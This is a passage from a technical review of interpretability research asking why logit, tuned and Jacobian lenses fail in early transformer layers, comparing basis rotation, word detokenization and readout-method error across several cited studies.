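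Standardizing is an affine map that rescales each coordinate separately without rotating anything. The tuned lens can learn this map too, so a gain from the tuned lens doesn't by itself show that directions have rotated. Part of the gain may come from shrinking a few unusually large coordinates.

### How far directions turn

More recent studies measure the turning directly. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, through the layers of 29 models. At each layer, Henry found a concept's direction by taking the average state for sentences that express the concept and subtracting the average for matched sentences that don't. Henry then compared the first and last directions in the range of layers around a peak in the separation between the two groups.

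The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Measurement noise can't explain a similarity this low, because noise alone gave 0.970. A probe direction found at one layer could therefore fail a few layers later even though the concept is still there.

However, Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so a change of direction could mean either that the model holds the same information in new coordinates or that it has added to the concept, so that "formality" in the last of these layers includes things it didn't in the first.

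*Off-Axis, On Purpose* helps separate these possibilities. If the coordinates change, everything in the state should turn together. Oskin fitted one rotation per layer to about 250,000 ordinary token states, without using any concept directions, and then tested whether it predicted where the concept directions would be one layer later. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer, and the rotation predicted their new positions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they didn't move. This is probably the best direct evidence for basis mismatch, since changes in individual concepts can't easily explain a shared turn.

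The same study suggests that this view does not extend to the final prediction. Oskin tested whether the middle layers already contain the prediction and a later layer only rotates it into place. Between layers 8 and 11, where the prediction appears, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could produce. The state's length also grew by a factor of 1.74, while a rotation preserves length. Oskin concludes that the late layers write the answer instead of rotating it into position.

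The share of new content was even higher in the first half of the network, where 81% of the state at layer 6 was new since layer 1. So the concepts that exist at an early layer do change coordinates together, but most of what a middle layer holds wasn't in the early layer in any coordinates.

This fits how the residual stream works, since a layer can change it only by adding to it. To turn a vector by 29 degrees without changing its length, a layer must add another vector about half as long ($2\sin 14.5^\circ \approx 0.5$). Changing coordinates therefore requires a large update, which the layer makes through the same additions that bring in new content.

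In larger models, the early layers do seem to do much of the turning. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examines each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. The paper calls layers 0 to 4 of Llama 3.1 8B "near-pure rotators", while the late layers mostly stretch or shrink directions without turning them. Training widened this difference. On a measure of symmetry, where lower values mean more turning, the early layers fell from 0.64 to 0.43 during training, and the late layers fell only from 0.98 to 0.86.

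But the early layers also scaled some directions about a million times more than others, whereas a rotation scales all directions equally. In the middle layers, the ratio was between a hundred and a thousand. If an early layer shrinks a direction almost to zero, a linear map can in principle recover the signal along it, but the map has to amplify the surrounding noise too.

### How much a learned map recovers

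*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares the two lenses layer by layer on GPT-2 small, a model on which the logit lens already works fairly well. The comparison measures how often each lens's top token was correct on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 |
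| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The tuned lens adds 5 to 8 points of accuracy at every layer from 0 to 9, less at layer 10, and nothing at layer 11, where the state is already in the output's coordinates. Basis mismatch predicts this pattern. The early gains are large in relative terms, with accuracy tripling at layer 0.

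At layer 4, the logit lens is 33.1 points short of the model's final accuracy, and the tuned lens recovers 6.7 of those points, or about a fifth. At layer 9, it recovers more than half of a much smaller gap. So in this model, a change of coordinates that a linear map can undo accounts for only a minor part of the early shortfall in next-token accuracy. The rest must come from content that isn't there yet or that only a nonlinear function can extract.

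The gain was larger in the middle of Oskin's custom-built model, where the learned map added more than 20 points of decoding accuracy. That model has 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained its components to respond in a way that people can interpret. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also reports results for individual feed-forward units, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. The logit lens decoded 38.7% of these vectors to a recognizable category of words. When Oskin counted a unit as readable if either the logit lens or the learned map could decode it, the share rose to 65.3%, and in one layer it rose from 15% to 73%. Some of that increase may come from giving each unit two chances to be decoded.

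About 35% of the units could not be read with either method. This may be partly because units in the same layer don't all write in the same coordinates, so a map fitted to the whole layer can make most of them easier to read but others harder. In the last layer, only about 10% of units were readable, although the learned map there was close to the identity. Wrong coordinates therefore can't explain the failure in that layer. Its units seem to make small adjustments across many words instead of promoting a few.

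All of these gains come from trained maps, so the content may already have been in the layer, or the map may have computed it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, avoids this question by training nothing. Oskin inserts a token into many contexts and averages the resulting states at each layer, which gives the token's typical direction there. These averages can replace the unembedding as that layer's dictionary.

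Oskin used this dictionary to test whether what one component writes matches what a later component responds to. Decoding the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component through its own layer's dictionary gave a correlation of −0.02. Decoding both through the reading component's dictionary gave 0.28, and real pairs scored higher than random ones in 76% of cases. The second correlation is modest, but decoding the writing component through the unembedding missed the link.

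Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) obtained the largest gains in early layers in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a study of newer models. They used the original tuned-lens code to train "representation lenses", which have the same form as the tuned lens, on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. From layer 1, the representation lens's top token matched the model's final choice at roughly 20–33% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens in the early layers.

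The researchers broke each layer's correction matrix into its strongest directions and measured how much these overlap from one layer to the next. The directions show which parts of the state the lens uses most. The overlap rose over about the first 20% of the network, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%.

Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first stretch of layers adds candidate words to the state, the long middle stretch narrows them down, and the last stretch rewrites the remaining candidate in the coordinates of the unembedding. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. By the end of the middle stretch, the representation lens matched the final token at about 56% of positions, while the logit lens matched it at 3–10%. The logit lens reached 30–50% only in the last stretch. In deeper models, the middle stretch grew in proportion to depth, while the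 other two stayed about the same length.

That is strong evidence that the middle layers hold predictive information that the unembedding can't decode. The evidence is weaker for the first layers, because many next tokens are easy to guess from the current token alone ("States" often follows "United"), and a lens can learn such pairs even if the layer has computed nothing about the context. The study also includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the model uses the directions the lens found.

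The tuned lens's affine map doesn't help in every case. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives each layer a score for how readable the answers to several kinds of question are there. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised the score at the last layer of a Qwen model from 0.002 to 0.576. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but didn't fix a similar problem at the final layer.

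*LatentLens* found almost no benefit from the tuned lens in models that take images. At the positions that hold image vectors, it beat the logit lens in only one of four models, by 1.8 points. In a model built on OLMo, it helped in early layers but made layers 24 to 31 worse by 31–44 points. The lens's maps learned from only about 1.15 million image vectors, compared with 65 million tokens for the original tuned lens, so they may have been badly trained. The model's prediction at an image position may also be a poor training target, because no word has to follow a patch of an image.

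### What the view predicts for early layers

If basis mismatch is the main cause of early noise, a readout that learns its own directions at a layer should succeed there even if the logit lens fails. For example, a linear classifier could identify an athlete's sport by layer 6 of Pythia 2.8B. The concealed answers fit this explanation less well. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* ran its readout at every layer of Gemma-2-9b, and the score was no better than the baseline in the early layers, rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell again towards the end. A rotation doesn't hide content from a readout fitted at the same layer, so the early failure suggests that the answer wasn't there yet, at least in linear form.

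Activation patching should also work on states that look like noise. Later layers are trained on states in the earlier layer's coordinates, so copying a state into another run should transfer its content even if no lens can decode it.

The view also predicts that early readouts should fail about as often on words the tokenizer keeps whole as on words it splits, because a change of coordinates applies to the whole state. If the readouts fail mainly on split words, or recover at the layer where the model combines the pieces, a change of coordinates is the wrong explanation.

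## The view that early layers are still assembling words

If a tokenizer splits "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", the embedding table returns the same vector for "or" in both words. So before the first layer runs, the state at "or" can't be used to identify the word with any lens or probe. Changing coordinates doesn't help, for the same reason that no map could separate the cat from the dog when the toy model stored both as (0, 1).

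The state at the first fragment can't identify the whole word, because attention has no access to later positions. At "po", the word could still be "pony" or "position". The model can only assemble the whole word at its last fragment, after information about the earlier fragments has arrived there. If the early layers are still doing this assembly, called detokenization, their readouts fail because the state doesn't yet represent the whole word.

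Names made of several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", need the same treatment.

### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues make detokenization the first of four stages of inference:

- Detokenization: early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering: the next layers work out what those words mean in context. A linear probe that tests whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences does best around the middle of the model.
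- Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many feed-forward neurons that each promote particular tokens jointly build up a prediction.
- Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the prediction narrows.

Part of the evidence comes from experiments that removed single layers, or swapped adjacent ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and overall the models kept 72–95% of their original top-choice accuracy. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The predictions spread out over a great many tokens rather than collapsing onto one.

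This sensitivity fits basis mismatch at least as well as it fits detokenization. Lad and colleagues themselves treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that moves each token from the embedding's coordinates into those of the residual stream, and they place the joining of fragments immediately afterwards. A model that lost this change of coordinates would fail even on text made up entirely of whole words.

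The researchers also measured attention, which in the early layers goes mostly to the tokens just before the current one and becomes less local with depth. They then compared 16-token sequences ending in a word split into four fragments with random sequences without such a word. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head that, at the word's last fragment, attends most strongly to its first. The head did not show this pattern on the random sequences.

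### How attention picks out the earlier fragments

Only attention can bring a word's fragments together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the first layer of GPT-2 small is suited to doing this. The analysis uses only the model's weights, so its results don't depend on a choice of prompts.

An attention head gives every available position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Kamoda and colleagues split the score into six terms. One of them depends on which tokens occupy the current position $i$ and the earlier position $j$:

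$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\,W\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two tokens' embeddings, $W$ is a matrix built from the head's weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scale factors from the normalization. When $T_{ij}$ is high, the head tends to attend from token $i$ to token $j$. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives the highest values of all 50,257 tokens to "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". When it is "Jackson", the top five tokens are all forms of "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

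The researchers then checked whether high values pick out token pairs that are common in web text. They scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 reached 0.88, but four of the twelve heads fell below 0.5, so only particular heads seem to do this. Two other terms depend on position and together favour nearby tokens, which makes "sap" far more likely to get attention when it comes directly before "iens" than when it appears a page earlier.

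This is good evidence that the first layer can find the right fragments, but it doesn't show what the model does with them. A whole word has no missing fragments, so something should switch this attention off for whole words. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found what does this.

### What each component contributes

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide the most detailed causal evidence. They took English words that a model's tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, so each split word could be compared with its intact version. They measured how well the model reassembled a word by its "canonicity", the cosine similarity between the state at the last fragment and the state of the intact word, both taken one layer before the last.

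Splits with higher canonicity are more likely to preserve the model's next-token prediction. In Llama2-7B, the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity led to the same top next token as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

They then paired a split that worked with one that failed. In one set of pairs, only the first fragment differed, as in "po" + "or", which works, and "err" + "or", which doesn't. They patched one component's output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. If the final state moved towards the intact "poor", that output had carried information about the first fragment. On their scale, 0% means the patch had no effect and 100% means the final state came as close to "poor" as in the successful run.

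Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. Copying anything at that position from before layer 1 had no effect, because no information about "po" had reached it yet. So in Llama2-7B the joining starts one layer after the one that was most fragile in the ablation experiments on other models.

The second set of pairs kept the first fragment and changed the last, as in "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which doesn't. Attention now brings nearly the same information to the last position in both runs, and copying its layer-1 output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward block closed 53%. The two steps can be written as

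$$h' = h + a, \qquad h'' = h' + m(h'),$$

where $h$ is the state at the last fragment as it enters the layer. Attention adds $a$, which depends on the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward block $m$ then works on the sum, where it can combine the two fragments.

Attention always moves some information between neighbouring tokens, so the effect might have nothing to do with words. To check this, Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention experiment on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the copy closed 6.2% of the gap for the two-word sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words.

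Attention contributes only a small signal, most of it from three of the layer's heads. The vectors these heads write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's embedding, so a lens applied straight after attention would be unlikely to find the word. The feed-forward blocks are mostly responsible for turning this signal into a word.

### Lookup or gradual composition

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) describe the feed-forward step as a lookup in an inner lexicon in *From Tokens to Words*. On their account, the model's feed-forward weights store representations of words, including words that have no token of their own, and the model uses the collected fragments to retrieve the right one. They found that the whole word appears in the output of feed-forward blocks a few layers before it appears in the state.

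To test whether the state depends on those outputs, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates at "ing" that matched the whole word. These updates occurred in only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference. The test is a little circular, though, because it deletes the vectors that point towards a word's embedding and then looks for the word in that same direction.

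A second test avoids the problem by measuring the accuracy of the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with no updates removed, 74% when they removed random updates, and 41% when they removed the updates that matched the country's name. The model therefore relies on these updates to use the word, not just to make it readable.

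Busigin and Pinter dispute the lookup description. When they scaled layer 1's feed-forward output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the block composes the word continuously instead of retrieving a stored entry. I don't think the experiment can establish that.

 Scaling a vector after the block has produced it would have a smooth effect even if the block had retrieved that vector whole.

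### When the whole word becomes readable

If detokenization occurs, a researcher should be able to recover the whole word from the model's state at the word's last fragment. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in two ways, mainly on Llama2-7B.

They first split words that normally have a single token into two to five pieces and compared the state at the last piece with every vector in the input embedding table. They used that table instead of the unembedding because they wanted the current word, not the next one. The right word started to appear after about layer 4, and at layer 15 it was the closest match for more than 80% of words. About 93% of words matched in at least one layer. For about 40% of misspelled words, the closest match was the correctly spelled word.

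This method can't work on words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no vector in the table. For these the researchers used Patchscopes, a technique that copies a state into a new prompt and has the model express it as text. They put the last fragment's state in place of the word in a prompt asking the model to repeat that word, and counted a success if the model wrote the whole original word. States from layers 5 to 7 worked best, with a success rate of 64%. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked.

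The two peaks are about ten layers apart. Some of the difference may come from the words, since one test used artificial splits and the other natural ones. But the first method also requires the state to line up with the input embeddings, whereas Patchscopes uses the model's own layers to interpret the state. The layer where a method first finds a word is therefore the latest layer at which the model could have assembled it.

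Models seem to assemble longer words in steps. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on the name "Layla", which their tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode "Lay" at the second fragment after the first layer, and "Layla" at the last fragment by the fifth. They saw this pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati. A readout partway through a word can therefore return a real but misleading word, such as "Lay".

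### How many layers assembly takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families and found the same two steps in all of them. The number of layers these steps took varied mainly with how a model represents position. They took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into the attention scores, and 5 to 10 in models that add a learned vector for each absolute position. Size, depth, tokenizer and training data did not separate the two groups.

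For some of these models, the table gives the first layer at which copying the last fragment's state closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
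| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Its results fall between those of the other two for short words, and it is as slow as the slower of them for long words.

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that relative encodings let a head single out the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. The weight analysis showed that GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby tokens, so models with absolute positions don't lack a general preference for neighbours, but that preference may not be sharp enough to single out the preceding token.

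In Llama2-7B, each extra fragment delayed the assembly of a word by fewer layers. Going from two fragments to three added about three layers, but even six-fragment words took only until layer 6. The middle fragments help by passing information along. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity at the last fragment dropped by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words.

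### When assembly fails

Whether a model pieces a split word back together can depend on where the word is split. Llama2-7B handles "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like the intact "advanced". After "advance" + "d", its top predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". Likewise, after "show" + "n" it predicts "ights".

Busigin and Pinter could detect these failures at layer 2. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and found the direction that separates the two groups' average states at that layer. On held-out words, they used this direction to distinguish successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation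 and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

The failures also weaken this view as an explanation of early noise. When the model fails to join "show" and "n", it still predicts sensible continuations of "n". A state that holds only a fragment should therefore decode into the fragment or whatever usually follows it, but early logit-lens readings often contain rare tokens unrelated to either. The failures appear in the model's final output, so they are only indirect evidence about early layers, but unassembled words alone probably don't produce these unrelated tokens.

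### Loose boundaries and averages

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between their stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages at once. An early layer may join the fragments of one word while adding facts about another. The term "detokenization layer" describes what such a layer mostly does, and the layer may still hold content that a better readout could find.

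They also warn that their curves are averages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In Llama2-7B, a word split into two fragments can be assembled by layer 2 and one split into six by layer 6, while a badly split word may never be assembled. A word that is a single token needs no assembly unless it is part of a name. An average over ordinary text mixes these cases, so it could improve gradually with depth even if many of the tokens change abruptly, each at a different layer.

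The view is also hard to test if detokenization covers names and set phrases as well as split words. Almost any token might then still need to be joined to its neighbours, so it is hard to say which early failures the view couldn't explain. A version limited to fragments of words is easier to test.

### Split words and whole words

If the narrow version is right, readouts should fail more often, and over more layers, on words that the tokenizer splits than on words it keeps whole. The difference should be largest in languages that tokenizers split into many tokens. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same content in English.

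In patching experiments, assembly takes longer when a word has more fragments, which supports the second half of the prediction. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with a readout in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the state at each layer. For Llama-2-7B, they compared the last fragments of 80,606 split words from Wikipedia with all other tokens.

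At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on both that token and the ones before it dropped quickly in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon failed to recover either token from the state at "Wars". Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it forms the whole word or name.

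Early layers clearly treat split words differently, as they must if this view is right. But the probes tested only for the fragments, so they show when the fragments disappear and not when the whole word becomes readable. The effect is also unreliable for individual words. When the researchers used it to pick out words and names from Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7B were split words or names, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8B. They missed the great majority of split words in both models.

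*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compares how well BERT's layers capture similarity in meaning between words. Split words improved more across the layers than whole words did, and performance usually peaked at different layers for different kinds of split. This agrees with the prediction, but in BERT information can pass between a word's fragments in both directions, while in a model like Llama it can pass only from earlier fragments to later ones.

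Testing the prediction with a lens is difficult because a lens can only return tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes how the J-lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction and score. A word that isn't a single token can't appear in the lens's output at any layer, however well the model represents it. Simply comparing words split into several tokens with single-token words would therefore favour the prediction even if word assembly had nothing to do with the failures.

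Artificial splits avoid this problem, since the word still has its own token, but they give the model unusual input. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct keeps 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when its input has random unusual splits. But models without instruction training consistently failed to continue such text fluently. If the lens fails more often on artificially split words in one of those models, the extra failures could simply reflect unfamiliar input.

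A fairer test could use the token that follows the word. The logit lens estimates the next token, and in many sentences that token is the same whether the word is whole or split. Researchers could run each sentence both ways, leave out the splits that the model fails to join, and compare how early the lens settles on the model's final prediction.

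## The view that the reading method fails first

A reading can also fail when the content is present and the researcher tries to correct for the change of coordinates. A lens replaces all the later layers with something much simpler, usually a single matrix. At layer 4 of a 64-layer model, that matrix has to approximate 60 layers of computation. If the approximation is poor, the output will be noise regardless of what the state contains.

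The Jacobian lens is the best test of this view because it is meant to correct the coordinates, yet it still returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens measures cause and effect. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The later layers process the altered state, so the final state at position $t$ changes too. Attention also carries the change to later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change in the final state at any position $t' \ge t$ is proportional to it:

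$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the earlier state.

This matrix differs from text to text. Nudging a state towards "basketball" may strongly affect a sentence that is about to name a sport and hardly affect a recipe. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general effect of a direction, so they averaged the Jacobian over starting positions, over all later positions and over a thousand texts resembling the model's training data:

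$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this becomes the formula for the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that a small change at layer $\ell$ reaches the output unchanged. This is nearly true in the last few layers, where the two lenses agree closely.

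Computing the matrices takes some work, but only once per model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that each text needs one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. It also notes that Anthropic's code skips the first 16 positions of each text, because these attract attention regardless of their content and have unusual statistics. A thousand texts may be more than necessary, since *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, reports that the lens seems to work well with ten texts of 128 tokens.

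The review also explains why a derivative should reveal what a state contains. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at the token "Jordan", before later text determines which are relevant. In some texts, the fact about basketball later leads the model to write "basketball". Nudging the state towards that concept therefore makes the word more likely at some later position, and the average captures this effect. Because the nudge is tiny, it shouldn't trigger further reasoning in the later layers, so the lens should show what the state already contains rather than what the model will infer from it.

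### What the early noise could mean

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why their lens fails in early layers. The lens may be unable to pick out content that is there, or the early states may hold no content that is linearly accessible, could be put into words, and affects the output.

One of their measurements makes the first possibility more plausible. In the early layers, the lens's directions for different words are crowded into a small part of the residual stream, so the lens ignores most of what a state contains. But the crowding could also occur because early states have few distinct effects on the choice of words.

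The J-lens doesn't fail completely in the early layers. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that mentioned a country, the country's name began to appear in the readout at that position after only a few layers. But the model had just read that word, so its appearance is weak evidence that the lens can find anything these layers have computed.

### Errors over many layers

A Jacobian is accurate for tiny changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state, which isn't tiny. The feed-forward blocks of many current models use the SiLU function, $f(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ grows. At $x=2$ the output is 1.76 and the slope is 1.09. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 2.18, which is 24% too high. At $x=-2$ the output is −0.24, but the slope times the input is +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

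The lens makes approximations like this at every layer between the state and the output. Ignoring movement between positions, the full Jacobian is a product with one factor for each remaining layer:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}=(I+A_L)(I+A_{L-1})\cdots(I+A_{\ell+1}),$$

where $A_k$ describes how the vectors that layer $k$ adds respond to a small change in its input. If every factor overstated a signal by 5%, the total would be 1.6 times too large after ten layers and almost 19 times too large after sixty. Real errors vary in size and direction and can partly cancel, so they needn't grow this quickly. Still, a lens could work well ten layers from the output and be useless sixty layers away.

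### Effects that cancel in the average

Averaging causes a different problem, which would remain even if each Jacobian perfectly described the effects in its own text. A direction can have a strong effect in every text and still disappear from the average if the effects differ.

Take a model whose final state has just two numbers, the scores for "hot" and "the". In an ordinary text, a nudge along some early direction $v$ changes these scores by (4, 1). In another text, which begins by announcing that every word means its opposite, the same nudge changes them by (−4, 1). The average is

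$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4,1)+(-4,1)\big]=(0,1).$$

The direction strongly affects "hot" in both texts, but the lens decodes it as "the". The normalization makes this worse because it rescales what remains after the averaging to a standard size. A weak leftover effect can therefore fill the top of the list and look like an unrelated word to a researcher.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out in general which directions survive. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for an effect $\tau$ tokens later. They show that the averaged matrix $J$ transmits a direction $v$ of length 1 with strength

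$$\|Jv\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a(v)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|$, is the average size of the direction's effect before any cancellation. The other two lie between 0 and 1:

- Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is the share of the effect that survives averaging over later positions. It is high for something like the topic of a document, which affects many later words in a similar way, and low for an effect that changes from one word to the next.
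- Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the share of what remains that survives averaging over contexts.

In the example with "hot", the effect in each text has size $\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\approx 4.12$, so $a(v)\approx 4.12$. There is only one later position, so $\rho_\tau=1$. The average effect has size 1, which makes $\rho_c$ about 0.24. The lens loses about three quarters of the effect, including all of the effect on "hot".

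Ostrow and colleagues tested the role of context in small two-layer transformers. The models had to track several hidden binary variables. The text sometimes displayed a variable's value, and a key in the preceding token determined whether that value appeared correctly or reversed. The key never reversed the first variable's value, reversed the second's one time in eight, and reversed the third's half the time. An ideal predictor would use the third variable's displayed value in opposite ways equally often, so the average effect of that value would be zero.

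As predicted, the lens ranked the three variables by how consistent their effects were. But the results were noisier than in the other experiments, and the third variable's context coherence was well above zero. The transformers had apparently learned a representation of this variable that depended less on the key. Cancellation may be weaker in trained models than in theory.

The researchers also examined a layer halfway through each of four open language models. Jacobians from individual texts often differed greatly from their average. On text not used to compute the lens, the directions it favoured had more consistent effects than random directions. This supports the theory's account of what the lens selects, but it is only indirect evidence about noise in early layers, because they measured coherence at a single depth in each model. We expect more cancellation further from the output,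 where more layers can make an effect depend on its context, but testing this would require measurements layer by layer.

The theory also implies that a concept's absence from the lens does not indicate how much of the state it accounts for. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours may explain almost all of the variation in a layer's states or almost none of it. They also propose a family of lenses that weight later positions differently, so that effects which alternate from word to word add up instead of cancelling. In a toy task, these lenses identified the expected variables. Applying them to the early layers of a language model would show whether the J-lens misses short-lived information there, such as grammar.

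### Average slopes and best fits

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer another explanation for the early noise. They compare the J-lens with the straight-line rule that best predicts the average of a text's present and future final states, $y$, from an intermediate state $h$. This rule has the slope

$$W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals $W^*$. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. For example, the slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$. When $x$ follows a standard bell curve, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. When $x$ is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line passes through both points and has a slope of 1.

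According to Yan and colleagues, the J-lens can go wrong in two ways. The states may not be Gaussian, which makes the average slope a poor choice of line, and the later layers may compute something that no line fits well. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output. The researchers conclude that this explains why the lens fails in early layers.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are well known to be far from Gaussian. Outlier dimensions are an obvious example. Yan and colleagues allow for this by treating it as an error, but if the error is large, the comparison with the best-fitting line doesn't explain much about why the lens ever works.

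Another problem is that these errors may not explain the noise. They measure how badly a linear map predicts the final state. An early state could be perfectly readable and still predict the final state badly because the later layers add so much, as they did in Oskin's small models. We would expect large errors in early layers if the lens fails, but also if the content isn't there yet.

Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each position affects itself and later positions, which bears more directly on the averaging. A small share of these pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of the strong pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that affected many others or were affected by them. The effects were less concentrated in the early layers, so an average there mixes contributions from more pairs.

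They then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs. Their score counts the layers and positions at which the lens's top ten words include a concept the model needs for the task. Averaged over six tasks, it rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the strongest 20% of pairs, and fell to 16.5 when they kept only 1%. So part of the J-lens's noise comes from averaging in pairs that contribute little. But the score didn't improve (16.6 before and 16.4 after) on questions that require two steps of recall, the task closest to hidden reasoning. The scores also combine all layers, so the gain may not have come from the early ones.

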